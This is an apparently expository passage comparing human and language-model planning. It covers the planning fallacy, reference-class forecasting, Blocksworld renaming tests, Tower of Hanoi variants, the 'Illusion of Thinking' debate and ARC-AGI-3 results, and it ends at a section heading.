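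Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded that promoters deliberately understate costs to win approval. They argued that honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the true figure and become rarer as planners learned, but the estimates were usually too low and had not improved in 70 years. The planning fallacy would produce the same pattern, which weakens their argument. Students with nothing to gain from a low estimate also err mostly in one direction and fail to learn from it. A promoter who will lose the contract by naming a realistic price does have a motive that the students lacked, but we can't tell from average overruns how much of the gap is deception.

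Others object that many overruns reflect changes in scope. If a city approves a tram line and later adds four stations, part of the extra cost pays for the stations. The size of an overrun therefore depends on which estimate the researcher starts from. This objection fits the opera house poorly, since the building shrank while its cost rose.

Reference-class forecasting applies the outside view to such projects. The planner collects similar finished projects (the reference class), finds how far each went over budget, and uses those figures to correct her own estimate. Suppose 16 of 20 earlier tram lines ran over by less than 50%. If she accepts a one-in-five chance of going over budget, she adds 50% to her estimate. Planners have used the method for the Edinburgh Tram and London's Crossrail, according to *The outside view*.

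Choosing the class takes judgement. Kahneman and Tversky point out that a broad class gives better statistics, while a narrow one is more like the case in hand. They also advised against simply copying the class average when the planner knows something useful about her own case. In its simplest form, their correction is

forecast = class average + p × (own estimate − class average),

where p runs from 0, if such estimates have been worthless in the past, to 1, if they have been perfect. If similar kitchens took 12 weeks to renovate, the owner expects hers to take 6, and p is 0.5, she should plan for 9.

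The method can be used without knowing why earlier projects ran over, because their overruns already include the effects of any lying by promoters or growth in the plans. But it works less well once promoters know that somebody will add 50% to their estimates, because they can submit lower ones.

Recalling past delays may also help with personal projects. In *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, Friesdorf (2020) had people recall how much later than predicted they had finished similar projects. This made their predictions less optimistic in three of four studies. In two earlier studies, merely knowing that they tended to finish late had not made people less optimistic.

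### Using memory for the steps but not the outcome

The planning fallacy is a problem for any simple claim that people plan from memory. The curriculum expert had the cases he needed but didn't use them until Kahneman asked. The students in the recall group had just written down their own cases. A hint to use the earlier story was enough for most people to solve the puzzle about the tumour and the rays, but here even a reminder to use the past made no reliable difference. At least for finishing dates, much of the error seems to come from simulating the project without retrieving how earlier ones ended.

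The simulation still depends on memory. A student who pictures herself typing an essay at her parents' house remembers the steps from experience but leaves out the delays. Plans made this way are often workable but take longer than predicted. In the study of everyday tasks, 81% of the students who had a deadline for their schoolwork met it, although most finished later than they had predicted.

Language models tend to overestimate how long their own work will take, the opposite of the planning fallacy. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three AI agents, language models that can use tools and carry out tasks by themselves, how long each of 222 tasks would take them. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were too high, depending on the model. All three models gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their actual median times were 13, 10 and 6 minutes. *Can LLMs Perceive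 Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found larger overestimates, with models predicting minutes, as a person might, for tasks that took them seconds. One possible reason is that the models learned about durations from text about people. If so, they are retrieving durations from the wrong reference class.

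## The argument that language models only retrieve, and the renaming test

If language models take their estimates of time from text about people, perhaps they take their plans from there too. Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks they do. He made the case in 2024, in one paper of his own and another with his research group, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Planning takes principled reasoning, which often means a hard search or a long chain of inference.
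2. Language models complete text by approximate retrieval, which is a different process.
3. When they do produce valid plans, their success depends on familiar words, and it vanishes when somebody changes the names in the problem.
4. So language models don't plan.

Kambhampati uses "planning" to mean more than knowing what people usually do. A planner needs to know which actions are available, and she may have recipes and old plans to draw on, but she still has to assemble these into a plan that works. That is hard because the parts of a plan can interfere with each other. Suppose she wants block A on block B, and B on block C, and can move one block at a time. If she starts by putting A on B, she will have to take it off again before she can move B. Kambhampati thinks many claims that language models can plan come from tasks whose parts don't interfere, or from plans that nobody tries to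 carry out, such as a wedding plan that is only read.

He calls what the models do instead "approximate retrieval". A database returns exactly the record it stored, whereas a language model, on his account, rebuilds a likely continuation of the prompt, word by word, from patterns in its training text. It can therefore mix material from different places and write things nobody has written before, but it can't be relied on to reproduce even a text it was trained on.

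Kambhampati and colleagues also argue from speed. A language model takes about the same time to produce each token however hard the question is. Some questions about whether a statement follows from a set of facts can take unlimited time to settle, yet the model produces "yes" or "no" as quickly as any other word. This is a good argument against a model that has to answer at once, but a weaker one against a reasoning model, which can write thousands of tokens first, and more of them when the problem is harder. They anticipated this reply and said that working step by step changes the original prompt or training. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the resulting system can't plan.

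As with the Tower of Hanoi, a correct plan doesn't show how the solver found it. Kambhampati compares this to the interview question of why manhole covers are round. The first interviewer to ask it may have learned something about how a candidate reasons, but an interviewer who asks it today mostly learns whether the candidate has practised on old interview questions. He needed a problem that a solver couldn't answer from memory but that would be no harder for a real planner.

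### Blocksworld with the names changed

Blocksworld is a standard planning problem in which a hand moves one block at a time until the blocks form a target arrangement. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the vocabulary of this problem but kept its rules. The table shows one action before and after the change.

| | Ordinary version | Renamed version |
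|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up a block | Attack an object |
| What must be true first | The block is clear (nothing is on it), the block is on the table, and the hand is empty | "Province" and "planet" are true of the object, and "harmony" is true |
| What becomes true | The hand is holding the block | "Pain" is true of the object |
| What stops being true | The block is clear and on the table, and the hand is empty | "Province", "planet" and "harmony" |

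The other actions change in the same way. Suppose a blue block is on an orange one and the goal is to put the orange one on the blue one. The ordinary plan is to unstack the blue block, put it down, pick up the orange block and stack it on the blue one. In the renamed version, these four actions are called feast, succumb, attack and overcome.

Both versions have the same state space and the same solutions. Classical planners don't use the meanings of the names, so renaming doesn't affect them. Drew McDermott introduced disguised problems into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs didn't depend on knowing a particular type of problem. Valmeekam and colleagues used the same method to test language models, and also tried a version that replaced the misleading words with random strings of letters and digits.

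### Near-total failure in early models

GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, attempted 600 problems in each version, all with three to five blocks.

| What GPT-4 received | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with misleading names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| The rules and a solved example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| A solved example with every step explained | 214 | 54 | Not reported |

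Feedback helped much more when the names were familiar. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 ordinary problems that GPT-4 had failed and had a checking program point out its mistakes, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 then solved 41 of them. With misleading names, it solved 5 out of 50 under the same procedure.

They also gave GPT-4's plans to a classical planner that starts from a faulty plan and repairs it. On ordinary Blocksworld, the planner averaged 8.9 search steps starting from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 starting from an empty plan. With misleading names, GPT-4's plan didn't reduce the number of steps. Valmeekam and colleagues compare this to case-based planning. The language model supplies something like CHEF's old recipe, and the planner adapts it.

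Other models of the time did no better. Kambhampati and colleagues report that Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of the ordinary problems and none of those with misleading names.

It seems very unlikely that GPT-4 was working from the stated rules, since it failed 599 of 600 problems. The random version was unpleasant to read, and many people might give up on it, but it included all the rules, and the problems were small.

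Kambhampati's test also deserves some credit because a high score after renaming could count against his view. On ordinary problems, his view is hard to refute. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems, the number of test problems it solved rose from 6 to 122 out of 600, but Kambhampati argues that such training only converts planning into retrieval. If a low score shows that a model can't plan and a higher score shows that it has a better memory, no score on those problems could count against him.

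Reasoning models soon began to get such scores. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that a model from OpenAI's o1 family, given one solved example, solved 247 of the 600 disguised problems. The model took 82 seconds per problem on average, while a classical planner solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Kambhampati's group wrote that they still believed approximate retrieval alone could not solve planning generally and robustly.

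### Much smaller drops in newer models

Corrêa and colleagues used 360 tasks that are far harder than the early Blocksworld problems. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some of the plans run to more than a thousand steps. The tasks come from eight domains, which are families of tasks that share the same rules. The researchers generated new tasks so that models would be unlikely to have seen the solutions. Each model had one attempt per task and no help from other software, and a program called a validator checked that every action was allowed and that the plan reached the goal. The researchers then gave the models the same tasks with every name replaced by a random string.

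| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 could no longer solve the tasks once the familiar names were gone, but Gemini 3.1 Pro could. Without meaningful names, Gemini solved three fewer tasks than the best classical planner. The names still helped it, since without them it wrote much longer reasoning traces and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. GPT-5 lost a quarter of its successes, too many to attribute to chance, but it still solved 152 of the renamed tasks.

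The retrieval account could still be right, because renaming hides the words but leaves the structure of the problem in place, and a model might recognise a puzzle from its structure. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the disguised domain in its reasoning traces. For example, it recognised that a set of random strings described pushing boxes around a grid, as in the video game Sokoban. It can then use whatever it learned about Sokoban in training.

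The model recognised four of the eight domains in this way and never recognised the other four. If recognition were keeping its score up, it should have lost more tasks in the domains it didn't recognise than in those it did.

| Domain | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| *Recognised:* | | |
| Blocksworld | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 14 |
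| Transport (deliveries by vehicle) | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 104 | 97 |
| *Not recognised:* | | |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary vehicles) | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 45 | 44 |
| Total | 141 | 134 |

Gemini lost seven tasks in each group. This is evidence against the idea that it succeeds by recognising the original domain behind the random names, but doesn't rule it out, because a model may recognise a domain without writing so in its trace. The two groups also differ in other ways, since Childsnack and Spanner involve a lot of repetition, which seems to suit language models. And with only one attempt per task, small differences are weak evidence. For example, Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with real ones, though the random names are unlikely to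 have helped.

Memory probably contributes general methods rather than stored solutions. In Blocksworld, Gemini often puts every block on the table and then builds the target arrangement from the bottom up. This method is well known, and Gemini could easily have learned it from its training text. But as with goal recursion in the Tower of Hanoi, a solver that knows the method still has to apply it to a new arrangement and keep track of where everything is, sometimes for hundreds of steps.

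If Kambhampati's group is right that approximate retrieval alone can't solve planning in general, then a model that solves nearly two thirds of a hard and varied set of new tasks, with names replaced by random strings, is probably doing more than retrieving. Kambhampati could answer that two thirds falls short of solving planning generally and robustly. That is true, but the best classical planner doesn't meet that standard either.

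### Where renaming still does harm

Other recent experiments found larger drops, mostly in weaker models. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced the names in 40 small Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones, a quarter of the names at a time. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 27 problems when all the names were ordinary, 19 when half were meaningless and 16 when all were. It always attempted a plan, and it failed by writing actions that were malformed or not allowed at that point.

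Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that would make other models fail. They used a solver to confirm that the renamed problems still had solutions. DeepSeek-R1 solved 89% of Blocksworld problems with ordinary names, 56% with random English words and 33% with the invented names.

Obadinma and Zhu then asked R1 to guess what each invented name stood for. It got most of them right, even where the names had ruined its plans. On a simple task about walking to an object, it planned well again once the researchers put R1's own translations into the problem. So R1 could translate the names and could plan, but it often failed when it had to do both at once.

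Training a model specifically for planning can make it more dependent on names. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes one such model that produced no valid plans for renamed Blocksworld. It tended to ignore the new description and write "pick up" and "stack" as usual, much as people sometimes follow a habit when they meant to do something else. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) likewise reports that models trained on ten domains relied heavily on surface details. In two new domains, their plans mostly obeyed the rules but looped or wandered without reaching the goal.

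The effect of renaming also depends on the kind of name used. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), models had to work out the state of a game several steps ahead from its written rules. Renaming lowered their scores only mildly. Real words with the wrong meanings lowered scores the most and random strings the least, which suggests that part of the damage comes from distraction. For example, if the action for picking up an object is called "attack", a solver has to keep ignoring the word's usual meaning.

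Nobody seems to have published a renaming test of the stronger models that came out later in 2026, so it isn't clear whether the gap has closed.

### The same puzzle with monsters

Psychologists had been running a version of this test on people since the 1970s. They used isomorphs, problems with the same structure told in different words. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) describes two isomorphs of the three-disk Tower of Hanoi. In both, monsters of three sizes each want a globe of their own size.

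| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Disks move between pegs | Globes move between monsters | Each monster's globe changes between three sizes |
| Move one disk at a time | Move one globe at a time | Change one globe at a time |
| Only the smallest disk on a peg can move | Only the largest globe a monster holds can move | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's can change |
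| A disk can't go onto a smaller one | A globe can't go to a monster holding a larger one | A globe can't become the same size as a larger monster's |

Each version has the same 27 states and the same moves between them, but people took about twice as long to solve Monster Change as Monster Move. Someone who searched the state space without regard to what the states were called would find the two equally hard. When Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tried a wider range of versions in 1985, the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original with disks and pegs.

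Their explanation is that people can't plan while they are still struggling with the rules. To check a move in Monster Move, a solver may have to compare globes held by two different monsters, keeping one in mind while she considers the other. In Monster Change, she also has to imagine the globe at its new size before comparing it. These checks make each move slower, but not enough to account for the difference in total time.

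People's solutions have two phases. In the first, they move slowly, break rules and end, on average, as far from the goal as they started. In the second, they finish quickly, with few mistakes, and at about the same speed in every version. Their pauses in the second phase suggest that they are planning two moves at a time, one to clear the way and one to make progress. In the first phase, they make such pairs of moves no more often than chance would predict. A harder version mostly prolongs the first phase, when people can't yet plan even two moves ahead.

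Kotovsky and Kushmerick built a computer model of this, with a working memory of about five items. In Monster Change, remembering one rule at first takes up four or five of them, which leaves almost no room for a subgoal. Each time the model breaks a rule, it is shown the rule again and may learn to store it as a single item, which frees enough space to plan. The model's choice of moves correlated with people's at 0.70 on average, compared with 0.44 for a program that moved at random. But some of the difference between the versions is built in, because Kotovsky and Kushmerick made the rules of Monster Move twice as likely to be learned after each mistake. They also mention a rival account by Anderson, in which people start without subgoals because planning takes more effort than simply moving closer to the goal, not because it is nearly impossible.

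If memory is the problem, a display that holds some of the information should help. Lewis and Spoor (1993), in *Thinking With a Mouse*, found that people who could manipulate Monster Change directly on a screen solved it in half the time that others took with pencil and paper. Much of the difficulty therefore came from how people had to handle the puzzle. But the disguise still mattered. Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000), in *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, gave 37 people three versions with a standard interface and twelve problems in each, and the Tower of Hanoi remained the easiest and Monster Move the hardest.

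Practice on one version generally made people faster at the next, but only two of the 37 could accurately say what the versions had in common. Gemini did better at this, since it could often name the puzzle behind the random strings.

### How far the comparison goes

No one seems to have published tests of people on renamed Blocksworld. Valmeekam and colleagues tested people only on the ordinary version, so the comparison between people and models has to be indirect.

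The monsters slowed people down, but people learned the rules from their mistakes and then solved the puzzle. GPT-4 rarely recovered, even with repeated feedback, so the human difficulty doesn't excuse its failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results look more like the human ones, because it worked much longer on the disguised tasks and solved nearly as many of them as of the undisguised ones. R1's trouble with translating and planning at the same time also resembles Kotovsky and Kushmerick's account of people, although the causes may differ.

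The test is hard to interpret because a solver has to both follow the rules and find a sequence that reaches the goal, and renaming makes the rules harder to follow. In a made-up example, a solver has a perfect method for finding the sequence but applies the rules correctly on only 99% of steps with familiar names and 90% with strange ones. Renaming then cuts its success rate from 90% to 35% on a ten-step plan, and from 74% to 4% on a thirty-step plan, even though it plans in the same way. A solver that only retrieved could produce the same drop, so the drop doesn't show whether a solver is planning or only retrieving.

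A drop in performance after renaming shows that the solver was relying on familiar content, as people do when they solve the disk version of a puzzle more easily than the monster version. To find out whether the solver can also plan, a researcher would have to let it learn the new names thoroughly and then test it on problems it hasn't seen. The people in the monster experiments did most of their planning only after they had learned the monster version thoroughly.

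## People and language models on the same planning tasks

Few experiments have given people and language models the same planning problems, and most of those used small puzzles. Several well-known tests of models had no human group, so readers have had to guess how people would have done.

### Fifty people and five blocks

When Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems, they also gave 50 people one problem each, picked at random from the same set. Thirty-nine people (78%) found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although participants weren't asked for the shortest plan. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the problems. With only 50 people, the true human rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 87%, but even 65% is far above GPT-4's score.

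People and GPT-4 read the same description of the rules, but they worked under different conditions.

| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Worked through one example on the screen | Read one solved example, or none |
| Aids | Advice to use pen and paper | None |
| Giving the answer | Wrote a plan freely, then matched each step to a list of possible actions | Wrote the plan as text |
| Reward | A $1 bonus for a valid plan, no bonus for an invalid one | None |

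The lack of pen and paper probably doesn't explain much of the gap between GPT-4 and people. Paper may have helped people a lot, because a person can draw the blocks and change the drawing after each step. The nearest equivalent for GPT-4 was to write out the arrangement of the blocks after every action. When it did this in one version of the test, after reading an example that showed how, it solved 214 problems instead of 206.

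The problems were also small. None had more than five blocks, and most needed eight steps or fewer, according to an earlier version of the study by Valmeekam and colleagues. The result shows that most people can make a short plan from written rules, but it doesn't show that they could make a long one.

GPT-4 often broke the rules, for example by picking up a block that had another on top of it. But even a second check that ignored what each action requires and what it undoes found that about 39% of its plans didn't reach the goal.

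The earlier version also describes a second group of 23 people, of whom 17 (74%) found a valid plan, so the figure of 78% was probably not a fluke. Another 22 people saw a plan suggested by an older model, and 18 of them succeeded. In a larger comparison, 48 people who saw GPT-4's suggestions were no more successful and no faster than 49 who worked alone. Three of the 48 accepted a wrong suggestion.

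In this comparison, people outperformed an old model on easy problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since solved far harder Blocksworld tasks, but nobody seems to have tested people on those.

### Apple's four puzzles

The most widely discussed test of planning in reasoning models is in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). They used four puzzles that they could make steadily larger.

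| Puzzle | What the solver must do |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, in at least 2^n − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one gap, in at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there |
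| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of n blocks |

Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The main comparisons were of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. All the models failed almost every time beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle.

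The reasoning models also wrote longer traces as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which they began to fail, their traces became shorter, even though they were well below their length limit. On easy puzzles, they often found the right answer early and then went on to explore wrong ones. People also misjudge when to stop thinking, as the clicking experiments showed, but they don't usually solve a puzzle and then keep looking for worse solutions.

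In another condition, the team gave the models a step-by-step method for the Tower of Hanoi to follow. They still failed at about the same number of disks. The result was similar for Checker Jumping, whose solution is less well known. The team considered this a serious weakness, since following a method should be easier than finding one. But it also suggests that finding a plan wasn't the models' main difficulty with these puzzles. Being told the method again doesn't help a solver who already knows it but makes mistakes carrying it out. The students who learned a form of the recursive strategy before attempting the Tower of Hanoi didn't do better either.

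The study had no human group. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) criticises it for this and suggests that the models' shorter reasoning traces may not be so strange, since a person who had to plan thousands of moves in her head would probably give up early too. That is plausible, but nobody has measured when people give up on these puzzles.

The only available comparison is a rough one, on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it nearly every time, while only about six in ten people finished within 15 minutes when they had to solve it in their heads. But the people had never learned the puzzle, which almost certainly appeared many times in Claude's training text, and Claude could write down every position it reached. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Claude was the better planner. It does show that a model can fail on a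 somewhat larger puzzle without being worse than people, many of whom didn't finish this one.

### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen (2025) soon replied to the study in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. One objection was that a list of moves can be too long for a model to write. At about ten tokens a move, 12 disks need 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, more than the 64,000 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could produce.

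This can't explain failures at eight or nine disks, since the eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stopped early on purpose. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But when a model stops on purpose, the moves it has already listed are correct. The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that the models usually went wrong at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten.

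A better explanation is that small slips add up, as with the imaginary solver who slipped once in every hundred moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time. If it made each of the 255 moves correctly with the same probability p, then p^255 = 0.182, so p is about 99.3%. The table shows how often a solver this accurate would finish without a slip.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Chance of no slip |
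|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

The solver is equally good at every size, even though these figures look like a collapse. R1 did fail almost completely with nine or more disks. The Apple team found that R1 still failed at eight disks when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens, but a model can make mistakes without randomness.

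Slips at a constant rate don't explain all the failures. If the rate were constant, the first slip should come equally early in a puzzle of any size, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve. It also went wrong after about four moves of River Crossing with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings. The Apple team suspects that the models had seldom seen larger versions of River Crossing because these are rare on the web. If that is right, the models relied more on memory than on search, as Kambhampati would expect. But this is a guess, because the team had no access to the training data.

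Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the Apple team had mistakenly counted every failure at those sizes against the models. The team later dropped those sizes and replied that most models had already failed at three pairs. Lawsen raised a similar problem with Blocks World, where the instructions asked for the shortest plan even though any valid plan would pass and is much easier to find.

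Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for a precise success rate. This shows that the models could produce the correct method, but not that they could have worked it out, because the program is a standard one that they could have memorized.

### What remained after the corrections

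Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked it for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, restarting it from the position it had reached. It still failed at around eight disks, so output length was not the whole problem. The risk of failure could still add up over many moves, though, because one mistake was enough to spoil an attempt.

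They also had two copies of the model take turns. Performance got worse, with problems starting at four disks. In most attempts the copies made only legal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without reaching the goal. That looks more like a failure of planning than a slip does.

Correcting the River Crossing test changed the results substantially. Gemini solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings, but had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large version is easy once a solver notices that two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, which keeps every actor with the right agent. With a boat for three, two pairs don't fit, so the solver has to split pairs and find one of the few orders that keep everybody safe. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much planning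 a puzzle takes.

Khan and colleagues gave language models the River Crossing puzzle with and without the ability to run code. OpenAI's o4-mini failed without code on a version with five pairs and a boat that holds three, and sometimes answered that the puzzle was impossible. When it could run code, it solved a version with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. Its first method was wrong, but it tested the method by simulation, found the mistake and switched to another. GPT-4o could also run code, but it submitted a wrong solution to the same puzzle without detecting the error. These are single conversations, so they show what a model can do but not how often it does it.

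Later models get further on puzzles like these, but they also fail once the puzzles get hard enough. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five models on nine puzzles, each with several levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro did best, solving most of the puzzles up to the fifth or sixth level, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview came second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically failed between the first and third levels on the harder types of puzzle. The models got furthest on puzzles that can be solved with a repeating method, such as the Tower of Hanoi, and failed earlier on those with many options at each step, such as Checker Jumping and Rubik's Cube.

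*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested models on the 8-puzzle, in which a solver slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. No puzzle needs more than 31 moves. With the prompt that helped each model most, GPT-5-Thinking solved 15 of 50 puzzles and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one. The models often lost track of the board and tried to slide a tile that wasn't next to the gap.

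To separate losing track from poor planning, Schepanowski and Ling then gave the models the current board and a list of legal moves, and asked for one move at a time. No model solved a single puzzle within 50 moves. This is stronger evidence of poor planning, because the models could no longer break the rules. But the only history each request included was the previous move, so a model that had worked out a route couldn't keep it and had to start again at every step. A person who forgot her plan after each move might also keep returning to the same positions.

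*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 and two other reasoning models did worse once a solution needed more than about 25 moves. Each puzzle was a straight corridor in which the player only had to keep pushing one box in one direction. The researchers call such puzzles trivial for people, but they didn't test any people. The models had to read the corridor's length from a line of characters and give exactly the right number of moves, so the test measures counting more than planning. A person who had to type "right" 60 times without watching the box move might well miscount too.

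### Reading the search in four-in-a-row

All of these puzzles measure whether a solver succeeds. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how models choose their moves in the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and his colleagues had used to estimate people's planning depth.

Twenty-seven models played each other in 1,404 games. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covered the 14 models with complete traces, which included DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. For each of 9,696 turns, GPT-5 used the trace to build a search tree of every move and reply the player considered. A sample of these trees closely matched trees that people had extracted by hand.

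The models' search trees were shallow. Their average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across models, with a mean of 1.78, while estimates for human players fall between four and six. Models with larger trees won more games, and GPT-OSS-120B searched more and won more when the researchers set it to higher effort. But win rate seemed to depend on how many first moves a model considered. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for that, depth didn't help predict win rate. This is fairly weak evidence that depth doesn't matter, because there were only 14 models and those that searched broadly also tended to search deeply.

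The more striking result concerns what the models did with the moves they had looked at. Recall the example in which Black has two candidate moves that seem worth 2.3 and 1.8, until a search finds a reply by White that cuts the first to 0.3. A player who uses her search will switch to the second move. A player who searches but ignores the result will still play the first. Chen and colleagues allowed for anything in between with the formula

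value = (1 − d) × first impression + d × value after search,

where d runs from 0 to 1. In the example, the player switches if d is more than a quarter, because that brings the first move below 1.8. For every language model in the analysis, the best-fitting d was close to zero. On turns where a model of pure first impressions and a model of full search predicted different moves, and one of them was right, first impressions won 1,236 times and full search 512 times. In people who had practised the game, the models with search had predicted moves better.

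A match with first impressions could still be a coincidence, so the researchers also edited the traces of three models. They deleted some paragraphs, let each model continue from the rest, and checked whether it chose a different move.

| What they deleted | How often the move changed |
|---|---|
| The final statement of the decision | 0–2% |
| That statement and everything about the chosen move | 32–60% |
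| That statement and everything about the most discussed rejected move | 0–1% |
| That statement and the deeper look-ahead about the chosen move | 3–5% |

So the trace did affect the choice, but the look-ahead in it hardly did. Putting the deeper paragraphs back changed the last figure by at most about two percentage points. One weakness of this test is that the models had already written the whole trace before it was edited. If a model found a good move by searching four plies ahead and then recommended it in a paragraph that mentioned no later moves, deleting the deeper paragraphs would not remove the result of that search. Even so, the edited traces and the fitted models agree, so it seems unlikely that deep search often decided the move.

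The comparison with people is less certain. Nobody can observe a person's search tree, so the human depth of four to six plies comes from a model fitted to people's moves, which probably overestimates how far ahead they look. The language models' depth comes from what they wrote. They may also look ahead inside the network without writing it down, in which case their measured depth is too low. Both errors would exaggerate the gap. The language models also received the board as a line of letters and digits, while people saw it as a picture. If a language model can't reliably work out what the board will look like four moves later, ignoring its own deep lines may be sensible.

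The human figure also comes from people who had played the game repeatedly. Collins and colleagues found that people playing a new game mostly choose as if they look one step ahead, and Chen and colleagues note that the language models behave similarly. But a human beginner saves effort by looking no further, while the models wrote out longer lines of play and then made little use of them. People also searched deeper with practice. This tournament doesn't show whether language models would, because they couldn't learn from one game to the next.

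The results may not apply to the strongest models, since GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 played in the tournament but their full traces weren't available. The tournament also had no human players, so we don't know whether people who look five plies ahead would have beaten the models.

### Unfamiliar environments

A test called ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to a direct comparison on new problems. It places the player in an unfamiliar interactive environment, where she has to act and watch what happens. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1%. The gap was far larger than in Blocksworld.

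Eight months later, the gap had mostly closed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gives the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The first quotes ARC Prize's own figures for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Test setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best models in March 2026 | At launch | Under 1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
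| Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

Changing the setup changed the same model's score by about 30 points, more than three times the difference between the two models on the standard setup. How Astra compares with people therefore depends heavily on which of its scores is used. The human result isn't quite comparable either, because an environment counts as solvable if some people can solve it, so the result doesn't measure how an average person would score on the whole set.

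ARC-AGI-3 also tests exploration, because a player has to learn how an environment works before she can plan in it. A low score may therefore mean that a model explored badly. But a model that scores 100% must be able to explore and plan well enough for these environments, and it can't have achieved that score by remembering a solution to Blocksworld or the Tower of Hanoi.

Success in one kind of environment doesn't guarantee it in another. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) reports a test from the same month that had models move through 50 mazes one step at a time. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model with the perfect score, solved 11, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7. Route length barely affected how far Astra got, but Astra did much worse when it had to operate a switch to open a gate. In the last 30 steps of a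 typical failed attempt, it wandered among about seven squares it had already visited.

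## Competence and performance: what a failure shows

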